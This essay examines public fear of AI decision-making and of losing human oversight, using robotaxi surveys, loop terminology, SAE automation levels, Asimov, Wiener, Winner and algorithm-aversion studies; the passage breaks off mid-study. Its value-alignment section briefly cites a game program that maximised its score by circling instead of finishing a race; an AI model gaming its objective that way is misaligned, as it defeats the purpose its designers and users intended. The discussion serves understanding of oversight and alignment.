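# Public fear of AI decisions and of losing human oversight, with evidence from driverless transport

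## What does it mean to be in or out of the decision loop?

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make decisions that a person would otherwise make case by case, such as whether an applicant gets a loan or when a car brakes. Many people distrust it, some because they expect the machine to make mistakes, and others because no person could stop it or answer for what it did, even if it was right. Psychologists, lawyers and engineers have studied this distrust, often as part of research on human oversight, which means any arrangement that lets a person understand, correct, stop or overrule an automated system. Driverless transport is a good test case because the vehicle makes decisions many times a minute and usually carries at least one of the people affected by them.

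Rides in robotaxis, self-driving taxis with no human driver on board, are now ordinary in several American cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, told California's utilities regulator in one filing that it provided more than 450,000 paid trips a week across four states with only riders in the car. The passenger enters a destination, gets in and watches the steering wheel turn by itself. Company rules forbid passengers from touching it. InsideEVs reported in *‘Resisting The Urge’* that if a rider grabs the controls, the car should stop safely and alert support staff.

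Someone in that seat may worry about three things, one of which is that the machine will make a mistake. The Motor1 article *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn’t Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic* described a man who filmed his Waymo appearing to head into oncoming traffic while he told a support agent on the phone that it was on the wrong side of the road.

People also worry that a machine will work as its makers intended but pursue the wrong aim. TechSpot reported that a woman felt trapped when another car followed her robotaxi and it kept obeying the traffic rules. The robotaxi had not malfunctioned, but a human driver might have run a red light to get away.

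Both passengers also faced the third fear, that nobody can step in. Jalopnik reported in *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* that a Waymo rider can ask the car to pull over, change the destination, or call an agent, who can call the police. Nearly all of these options are indirect. The fears also call for different remedies. Better sensors would reduce errors but would not help the woman who was being pursued, and a stop button helps only a passenger who is safer when the car is stopped.

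### Gates and switches

Strictly, an automated decision is one that takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Engineers and lawyers describe a person's involvement with the image of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each decision. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions in which the human had different jobs: preventing accidents in aviation, authorising the use of force in the debate on autonomous weapons, and supplying training data in machine learning.

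Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, clarify the distinction by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process would then produce no decision, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the decision would go ahead anyway but the person could have changed or blocked it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. An influential older scale of automation treats two such arrangements as neighbouring steps. On the first, the computer acts if the human approves, and on the second, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The difference is large for a distracted human, whose silence blocks the action on the first step but permits it on the second.

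The same person can be in, on or out of the loop for different decisions. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The most a human could do about the braking is adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A robotaxi passenger's position is similarly mixed. The passenger is on the loop for where the trip ends, because they can ask the car to pull over, but out of the loop for steering.

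The company's remote staff provide remote assistance, meaning they advise a car that cannot resolve a situation alone. This is probably not the role many riders assume they have. According to Waymo (2024), the driving software evaluates their advice, stays in control of the driving throughout, and may stop the car even after they have advised it.

A person's position in the loop also guarantees very little by itself. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" even with a human supervisor if that person had so little scope to act that the weapon was effectively out of human control. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing*, arguing that the loop metaphor mostly serves to make systems look safer than they are, much as "greenwashing" makes polluters look cleaner. That seems too harsh, since the metaphor at least separates approval from supervision.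 But they are right that the public learns almost nothing from hearing "there is a human in the loop" without also knowing what that human can see, how long they have and whether they have the authority to refuse. Baum and Laux reserve the term human oversight, in its legal sense, for cases where the person is prepared and able to intervene effectively. How often real supervisors meet that standard is an empirical question, and attention and skill both tend to fade with disuse.

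### Who watches the road

For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International maintains jointly with the international standards body ISO. It sorts driving features into six levels by which parts of the driving task the human keeps.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must take over if something fails |
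|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share it | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready to drive |
| 4, high automation | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

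People often use "driver assistance" for Level 2 as well as Level 1, since at both levels a person must supervise and remains responsible. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The levels describe the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what that person actually does, so someone who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver, though a negligent one.

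A Level 2 driver is on the loop for steering, because the system steers by default and the driver corrects it. At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road and so drop out of the loop, but must come back in when the system asks or when something in the car evidently fails. At Level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, nobody inside has any duty to take over. If the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, it has to bring the car to a reasonably safe state by itself.

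Under the standard, a system up to Level 3 must release control immediately when the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. There is a sensible case for allowing this, since an abrupt handover to someone half asleep could be more dangerous than carrying on. But the delay matters a good deal for the fear that nobody can step in, because the passenger loses the final say over who drives, at least for a while.

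### Trust, reliance and acceptance

People use "trust" to mean several things that don't always occur together. Automation researchers often start from a definition by John Lee and Katrina See, quoted in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025). Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability is essential because a person with nothing to lose has no need to trust anything.

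Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear, because people also rely on machines to save time or effort. A nervous rider may take a robotaxi at two in the morning because nothing else is available, while someone who trusts the cars completely may live in a town that has none. Too much reliance and too little are both failures, which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. The goal is calibration, a match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is.

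Acceptance is broader than either. It means willingness to use a technology or to tolerate other people using it, so a pedestrian who will never ride in a robotaxi can still accept or reject robotaxis. None of these determines whether a person could take over if necessary. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that someone can happily delegate the driving while in no state to resume it, and that someone who distrusts the automation can be perfectly able to intervene. A survey that measures only trust therefore doesn't show how many people would ride in the cars or how many would want to keep them off their street.

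### Two kinds of exclusion

People can be out of the decision loop in two ways. An operator can lose the ability to intervene, like a driver who no longer steers. A person affected by the decision can also have no say in it, like a loan applicant, or a cyclist who shares the street with robotaxis but never agreed to them.

Having a human supervise a decision is different from giving the people it affects a say. A bank that makes an employee sign every refusal has put a human in the loop, but the applicant has no more say than before. If a town held a vote on where robotaxis may run, its residents would have a say even though nobody would be supervising any particular turn.

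European Union law has provisions that bear on each. Article 22 of its data protection regulation, the GDPR, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" and protects the person the decision is about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the human intervention it provides for as one of the safeguards on which legal regimes rely. The article can also cover earlier steps in a decision. Baum and Laux note that the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the people who run a system, who must be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs and override them. Lawyers widely read the GDPR article as requiring a gate, while Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act instead requires a switch with a competent person at it.

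Robotaxi passengers are excluded in both ways. They sit where the operator used to sit, and they bear the consequences of decisions that the company's engineers shaped in advance.

### Asimov, Wiener and Winner

These worries are much older than the technology. Asimov (1950) gave one of them its popular name, the "Frankenstein complex", in "Little Lost Robot", a story in *I, Robot*. His robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. At a research station, the robots keep dragging physicists out of radiation that is harmless for short periods, so the government secretly orders a few robots without the clause about inaction. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's psychologist, is appalled. She argues that robots are physically and to some extent mentally superior to people, and that only the First Law keeps them obedient. Her colleague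 teases her about her Frankenstein complex but concedes that it has "a certain justification", which is why the law exists.

Asimov thought the fear of robots was mostly unreasonable, yet the trouble in his story starts when a robot obeys an order. An irritated physicist tells it to go lose itself, so it hides among sixty-two identical-looking robots.

Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), a founder of the study of control in machines and living things, rejected the assumption that a machine can do only what people put into it and so stays open to human interference. After ten to twenty hours of play, checkers programs of the day could already beat the people who had written them. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand such a machine, but thought this might happen long after it had finished its task.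 He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react.

Wiener saw that an off switch is not enough, because someone also has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. In his industrial example, a program runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The owner's problem is a lack of information, since nothing in the factory moves especially fast. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". This conclusion connects the fear of wrong aims with the fear that nobody can step in. His evidence was slight, consisting of a few game-playing programs and some fables about magic that grants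 wishes too literally, but his reasoning does not depend on it much.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) moved the question from single machines to large organisations. He used the title phrase for every version of the idea that technology has escaped human control, an idea he called bizarre on its face but still worth explaining. One of his cases is from 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm had ordered the German army to mobilise, then heard that Britain might keep France neutral and told his chief of staff, General von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. The timetable had taken a year to prepare, and just one of the forty army corps needed 140 trains, not counting its supplies.

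Historical evidence suggests that the army could have stopped, as Winner acknowledged, which lends some support to an objection he quoted from the economist Seymour Melman, that men may be captives "but only of other men". On that view, the Kaiser lost control to his general, and talk of runaway technology obscures who was responsible. Winner would reply that large systems themselves make it hard to see who is responsible. Discussing the trial of Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, he observed that people close to the killing said they were small parts of a vast mechanism, while those far away said they could not know what was happening. This adds a fear that Wiener had left out, that nobody will be answerable when a system does harm.

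### What "human values" can mean

Wiener's phrase about the purpose people really desire does not specify which people, or what counts as their desire. Computer scientists call this the problem of value alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a machine might be aligned with. Three of them cover most of what people seem to mean when they ask for machines that respect human values.

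A machine could obey instructions, but it may take them too literally, as Asimov's robot did. Gabriel cites a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Working from what people intend, or from the preferences their choices reveal, helps somewhat, but people also choose things that harm them, and people who have had little often learn not to want more.

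A machine could instead serve a person's interests, meaning what is actually good for them. It would then not help people hurt themselves. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and people's interests can conflict. The woman being pursued had an interest in running the red light, while anyone on the crossing had an interest in her car stopping. A pedestrian there would probably have chosen the aim that seemed wrong to her. According to Jalopnik, Waymo cannot let riders command the car because they might order something illegal. The design therefore puts a shared rule above the passenger's instructions and sometimes above her interests.

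The remaining option is for the machine to respect moral rules that people share. Rules can rank the other considerations, as Asimov's laws do when they place obedience below human safety, but someone has to choose the rules. Gabriel argues that building even the true morality into powerful machines would amount to domination, because a person who had found it could not expect to persuade everyone else by reason. He looks instead for principles that people could each accept for their own reasons, and human rights are a leading candidate. Widely supported rights, such as those against violence, give a machine little guidance on what to aim for, and support is weaker for rights that give more, such as rights to health care and other goods.

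Much technical work has avoided the issue by assuming one human and one machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to focus on the wishes of a single operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. Developers of driverless cars for public roads can hardly consider only the user, because most of the people a car could hit are not its users.

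## How many people fear decisions made by AI, and what do they fear?

For about ten years, pollsters have found that most Americans say they would be afraid or uncomfortable in a driverless car. The size of that majority depends a good deal on whether pollsters ask about fear, comfort, safety or willingness to ride. The same person, answering honestly, can sound frightened in one poll and fairly relaxed in another.

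### A decade of AAA surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AAA, the American Automobile Association, which asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. In early 2017, 78% said they would, the same as the year before (Fortune, 2017). The share fell to 63% by the end of 2017, then rose to 73% by spring 2018, after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). It was 54% in 2021, barely changed in 2022 and then rose by 13 points (Teslarati, 2024).

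| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Another result from the same survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% would trust the car, 4% were unsure |
| Late 2017 | 63% | 73% thought they drove better than average |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | 83% of women and 63% of men were afraid |
| 2019 | 71% | 19% would be comfortable with loved ones riding |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% would trust the car |
| 2023 | 68% | 22% expected driver-support systems to drive unsupervised |
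| 2024 | 66% | 9% would trust the car, 25% were unsure |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% would trust the car, 26% were unsure |

Drivers probably didn't grow more comfortable with self-driving cars, even though the share who said they were afraid fell from 78% to 61%. The share who would trust the car also fell, from 19% in Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) to 13% in 2025, according to the radio station KQAK. Over the same period, the share who were unsure rose from almost none to about a quarter.

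Part of the change may come from how AAA conducted its surveys. It telephoned 1,014 adults in spring 2018, whereas most people completed the January 2025 survey online (Puma, 2025, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). People tend to choose "unsure" more often when they see it on a screen than when they have to volunteer it to an interviewer.

The rise in fear in 2023 is harder to dismiss. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who were afraid rose by 11 points and, according to the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book, the share who would trust the car fell from 15% to 9%. The five-point fall in fear from 2024 to 2025 may be due to chance. AAA interviewed 1,095 adults in 2025, of whom 888 qualified, which gave a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 survey was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points between the two.

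AAA has never been sure why the fear persists. Its director of automotive engineering, Greg Brannon, said that people might be paying close attention to incidents, or that it might "simply be due to a fear of the unknown" (Insurance Journal, 2019). The rise in 2018 fits the first explanation well. If the second were right, fear should fade as people hear more about the cars, but so far it hasn't. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (June 2026) reported that awareness was still growing but confidence was not keeping pace.

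AAA does not appear to have published a 2026 figure for the same question. In April 2026, its research arm, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, released a separate series with more consistent methods, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*. Each year the foundation surveyed roughly 1,800 to 2,200 people online, showed them a video about the levels of automation, and used the same definitions. It analysed only licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding of the subject. Their trust rose in Level 2 systems, which steer while a person supervises, but fell in Levels 4 and 5, where no one has to supervise. Their comfort with the idea of a fully automated taxi or private car also fell.

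Of the 316 drivers who answered near both the start and the end of the period, more than half of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level, and nearly half of those who first wanted no automation later chose some. Some of this movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because a person who starts at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. The foundation warns that these drivers may not represent the country.

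Gallup found a similar change when it repeated a 2018 question in October 2025. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 58% of Americans thought the roads would be safest if all or most cars had human drivers, up from 47% in 2018. The share who preferred all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%, while the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%. Many people therefore seem to expect driverless cars to become common without believing that they will make the roads safer. These two series are better evidence than the AAA fear question, and both suggest that distrust of full automation has grown somewhat since the late 2010s.

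### Los Angeles, Texas and London

In a national poll in February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% said not too comfortable or not at all, including 43% who chose "not at all". In another national poll a month later, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, asked 2,081 consumers whether they would ride in a robotaxi, and 53% said no. TechYes reported that 42% would refuse even if told that the ride was "100 percent safe". Some of these people may object to more than the risk of a crash, but others may not have believed the assurance.

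*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), published by Scripps News in October, reports that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, though many were not ready to give up control completely.

*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where robotaxis already operate. The survey ran from February to May. Only 9% of respondents rated autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest share for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for an Uber or Lyft with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. The absence of a driver therefore worries people who fear crashes, but reassures some people who fear harassment or crime by a driver.

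The 9% figure needs careful interpretation because someone who does not rate a car "safe" has not necessarily rated it unsafe, and only 5% of these residents had used a driverless service in the previous year. The researchers also said they could not tell whether people distrusted the technology or feared how other drivers would react to it.

Opinion can differ between cities in the same state. In June, FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reported that 36% of respondents in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Austin also had the largest share, 73%, who wanted Tesla's robotaxi service stopped until the company could show that it was safe. People can think well of driverless cars in general and still distrust a particular fleet. The poll came from SAVE-US, a group that campaigns for safer autonomous vehicles, and FOX 4 gave no sample size, so the differences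 between the cities may be less reliable than they look.

In June, before robotaxis had become a common sight in London, YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). It found that 42% opposed driverless taxis in the city, 29% supported them, and 29% took neither side or didn't know. Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly's transport committee, called the strength of opposition "concerning". But a fair number of the doubters may change their minds. In November, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reported that most Londoners felt uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers. Among the eight nationalities YouGov compared, Britons were the most wary.

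### Malfunctions, hackers and jobs

In polls about driverless cars, people's top concerns are usually mistakes and breakdowns. Respondents to the London survey could choose up to three concerns from a list; 48% chose the car's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% chose collisions and 39% chose technical failure. The AAA Foundation asked American drivers to rate each concern separately. In 2025, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car might malfunction, compared with 47.2% for Level 2 cars.

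In the two surveys, only 13% of Londoners chose hacking as a concern, while 68.1% of the American drivers were very or extremely concerned about it. For privacy, the figures were 7% and 61.4%. Americans may well worry more, but much of the gap must come from the form of the question. The American drivers could rate every item as very worrying, whereas Londoners had only three choices and had to leave most items out. Privacy did matter to Londoners, since only 17% said they would trust the companies with their personal data, but other concerns mattered more to them.

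Neither list included the fear that a car might work exactly as designed and still do the wrong thing. The closest option was probably the one about unexpected situations, but it could cover both a car that fails to recognise an emergency and one that recognises it but puts the traffic rules first. The polls therefore give little idea of how common this fear is.

Researchers have asked more about human control, and the results depend on whether respondents have to weigh it against other concerns. In London, 28% chose the absence of a human driver as one of their main worries. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same proportion thought that communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. These answers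 concern two kinds of control, the operator's power to intervene and a say for the people whom the decisions affect.

Only about one in five of the same respondents trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the survey put to them. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to trust its reliability, yet they wanted manual control and a community say just as often as everyone else. This is some of the best survey evidence that the wish for control is more than a fear of error, because a wish that came only from doubts about the machine should be weaker among people with fewer doubts.

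The answers do not show how much respondents would give up for that control, because the question did not mention that a steering wheel in a robotaxi might let a drunk or panicking passenger cause a crash, or that a human operator on board would raise the fare.

People also worry about liability. In RABA Research's *RABA Texas Survey* (2023), 53% of respondents wanted to hold both the company operating a driverless vehicle and the owner of its software responsible, while 12% wanted to hold only the software's owner responsible. In the 2026 Texas poll, support for mandatory fines when a company's technology malfunctions ranged from 72% to 79% across cities. These answers suggest that people want someone held responsible for a failure, but they don't suggest that people avoid riding in the cars for fear of going uncompensated.

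Fear of job losses differs from fear about safety, because a perfectly safe car would not relieve it and would probably make it worse. A quarter of Londoners chose job losses as a main concern, which put jobs sixth on the list, whereas Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reported that Britons feared job losses most. Londoners may differ from other Britons, but a different list of options could also explain the difference in ranking.

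Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people with more education, higher incomes or more knowledge of automated vehicles were more willing to ride in them, ABC 10 News reported. These people were also more likely to think the technology could disrupt jobs and widen inequality. A survey that asked only about willingness to ride would miss these concerns about the cars' effects on other people.

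### Who is more afraid

Women are warier than men in almost every survey that compares them. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), based on 1,542 interviews that July, found that 58% of men and 31% of women were likely to try a self-driving taxi. In Gallup's poll, 42% of women and 29% of men thought the roads would be safest with human drivers only.

An AAA survey found men much less afraid of driverless cars than women, although men are more likely to overrate their own driving. In AAA's previous survey, 73% of all drivers and about eight in ten men considered themselves better than average. Fortune (2018) attributed the fear of driverless cars largely to this overconfidence, which is a popular explanation. Overconfidence may make some individuals reluctant to give up control of the car, but it cannot explain the difference between the sexes, because it would make men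 more afraid than women.

Age matters at least as much. Marist found that 13% of adults under 30 were "not likely at all" to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 51% of those aged 60 and over. In London, however, support was highest among people aged 35 to 49. Views also differ by income and education. Gallup found that 48% of lower-income Americans thought traffic would be safest with only human drivers, compared with 22% of higher-income Americans.

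These differences overlap with differences in experience of driverless cars, which is rare. Batur and Pendyala found that 10.2% of men and 4.1% of women had ridden in one, and that people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have done so as people aged 65 and over. Riders are far more comfortable with the cars than non-riders, but because riders chose to get in, the gap doesn't by itself show that riding reduces fear.

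### Afraid but willing

Some people are afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle but do not rule it out. In AAA's 2025 survey, 61% of drivers were afraid, but 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, so at least 8% were afraid without ruling it out. Marist found that 45% of respondents were likely to try a service "such as Waymo".

More basically, nearly everyone surveyed has to imagine what a driverless ride is like. Pew found that 5% of adults had ridden in a driverless car, Batur and Pendyala found 7% and Gallup found 10%. Gallup's figure is the highest even though its survey came first and robotaxis have been spreading since. Sampling error and different question wording could explain some of this discrepancy, and some people may have counted a ride in a car with driver assistance. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported in 2023 that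 22% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot to drive without supervision. If people are unsure which cars drive themselves, it is hard to know what they have in mind when they say that such cars frighten them.

AAA surveys drivers, which also affects its results because it leaves out people who cannot drive because of blindness, age or the cost of a car. These people may have the most to gain from a driverless taxi, and it would be useful to know whether they are as afraid as drivers are.

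Sponsors can influence a poll by choosing the questions. In March 2026, the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026) commissioned a survey of 2,023 adults and announced that 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. In the same survey, 83% were concerned about tractor-trailer trucks. By this measure, driverless cars worry Americans about as much as trucks they already meet on most long drives. Someone who read only the first figure in a newspaper could think driverless cars were unusually worrying.

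The group reported its policy results both as a share of all respondents and as a share of "those with a stated position", which leaves out people who had no opinion. Support for a "vision test" for driverless cars was 76% by the first measure and 92% by the second. The second figure is accurate, but many respondents had probably never considered the question, so the share with no opinion is also a relevant finding.

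Question wording can also raise the figures, as RABA's Texas survey shows. RABA asked how concerned people were that driverless vehicles "are a threat to public safety", which suggests a threat before respondents have given their view. In the same survey, 80% supported a proposal to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle on Texas highways, but on this question they could answer only yes or no. With so large a majority, a fairer question would very likely still have found one, though it might have been much smaller, particularly if the question had mentioned the cost.

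### From cars to AI in general

Americans are also uneasy about AI outside cars. In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, October 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each. In one of them, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure should not be read as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe, because people who choose "somewhat concerned" may be very afraid or may only be agreeing that the question sounds serious.

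These polls measure something broader than fear of automated decisions. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because of its effect on schools or electricity bills without objecting to a computer that approves loans. The main worry also differs from the one about driverless cars. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August 2026 that job replacement was still the leading fear about AI, whereas most lists of fears about driverless cars put malfunctions or crashes first. People seem to worry more about their working lives when they think of AI in general than when they think of driverless cars, where they fear being harmed on a particular trip.

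*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 56% of the AI experts surveyed, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Yet more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half worried that government regulation would not go far enough. Similarly, the robotaxi riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey trusted the technology much more than other people did but were just as likely to want to be able to overrule it.

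## Why does a machine's mistake cost more trust than a person's?

Algorithm aversion means preferring a person's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. It can lead to worse decisions, because statistical models usually forecast better than people do. One review of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour found the models about 10% more accurate on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cited that review in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and asked why people still choose the human forecaster.

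They suspected that the aversion grows when people watch an algorithm work. Every forecaster makes mistakes, but people may lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work twenty minutes late. Most drivers would shrug this off if the detour had been their own idea, but many would stop trusting a GPS device that had suggested it.

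### Betting on the model

The researchers ran five studies in which participants and a statistical model used the same information to predict real outcomes, such as how well past business students had done. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people either to a practice phase that showed the right answers alongside human forecasts, the model's forecasts, or both, or to a control group that skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the accuracy of the human forecasts, usually their own, or the model's.

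The largest study, Study 3b, had 1,036 participants. They guessed where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population rank and its number of major airports. After ten practice rounds, they made one paid forecast, worth a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each place it was off. The model's paid forecasts were off by 4.32 places on average and the participants' by 8.34. Participants would have earned an average of 49 cents by betting on the model and 30 cents by betting on themselves.

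After choosing, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster on a five-point scale. They also estimated how many of the fifty states each would rank exactly right.

| What the group saw in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves | States they expected the model to get exactly right | States they expected to get exactly right themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 | 2.92 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
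| Their own forecasts | 3.61 | 2.78 | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| The model's forecasts | 3.34 | 2.83 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.90 | 15.8 | 8.6 |

People who had watched the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.34, compared with 3.75 in the control group. The two groups had about the same confidence in their own forecasts, even though their errors were about twice as large as the model's. In all four studies that compared the conditions, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it.

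Across the five studies, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of four studies that difference could have been due to chance.

The table also shows that every group still had more confidence in the model than in themselves. But most people across the five studies bet on the model only if they trusted it more, and those who trusted both equally usually bet on the human. The model's errors could therefore lead people to bet on the human by narrowing the gap in confidence, even if people didn't come to think the model was worse.

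People also lowered their expectations of themselves. The control group expected the model to get about 30 states exactly right and themselves to get about 17. The true figures were 6 and about 2. Practice roughly halved both estimates. By this measure, people seem to have learned about as much from their own mistakes as from the model's, but they lost confidence only in the model and bet on it less often.

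Some of this leniency may be towards oneself rather than humans in general. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Confidence in the stranger was 3.11 in the control group and 2.79 among people who had seen only the stranger's forecasts. The equivalent figures for the model were 3.30 and 2.86, so confidence was lower by 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the stranger, a fairly small difference. However, the stranger's errors were larger, and seeing them did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the stranger. Most people asked about driverless cars can compare them with their own driving, which they tend to rate highly.

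Dietvorst and colleagues did not find a way to reduce the aversion, but in later experiments, letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts reduced it. This effect probably has more to do with control than with error.

### Why machine errors weigh more

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. The control group's estimate that the model would give 30 exact answers out of 50 supports this, since anyone who expected that many was bound to be disappointed. But disappointment can't fully explain why people then chose the human, because every group still thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right. Among people in Study 3b who thought so, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

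Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later gave a different explanation for the wish for perfection, according to Chicago Booth. They found that people care less about each further unit of error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels bigger than the difference between being off by ten and off by twelve. Suppose one forecaster is always off by five, while another is exactly right half the time and off by ten the other half. Their average error is the same, but many people would pick the second for the chance of a perfect answer. Human forecasters tend to be more erratic than machines, so this preference favours them.

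Chicago Booth suggested that the same preference could delay the adoption of self-driving cars if people believe a human driver is more likely to decide perfectly. This seems doubtful, because the worst decision on a road kills someone, while the worst forecast in these experiments cost a small bonus. Few passengers would accept a higher chance of dying or killing someone in exchange for a higher chance of a flawless ride.

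People also think that machines do not learn. Participants in the 2015 studies rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right about that model, which did not change. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research in which people's reliance fell more after an algorithm erred than after a person did, unless the algorithm could learn. If this explanation is correct, the difference in lost trust should be smaller for machines that visibly improve, though a passenger cannot easily tell whether a robotaxi company has fixed the fault behind an earlier mistake.

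The kind of mistake matters too. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge an AI by what is hard for humans, so they treat its failures on tasks that people find easy as strong evidence of its overall ability. A person who can't add two small numbers probably can't do calculus, but the same inference is much weaker for a machine, whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. One rider in Austin reported that a robotaxi drove towards oncoming traffic, a dangerous error that few sober human drivers would make. Someone who saw this might conclude that the car is bad at everything, including things it does better than people, such as watching in all directions at once.

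*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested whether people are harsh towards machines or towards anything unfamiliar. In the first study, 594 Americans read about a college that wanted to spot applicants who would fail to graduate. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 such students. The researchers also varied which of the two was the conventional method, meaning it had been in place for ten years, 85% of the industry used it and the system depended on it.

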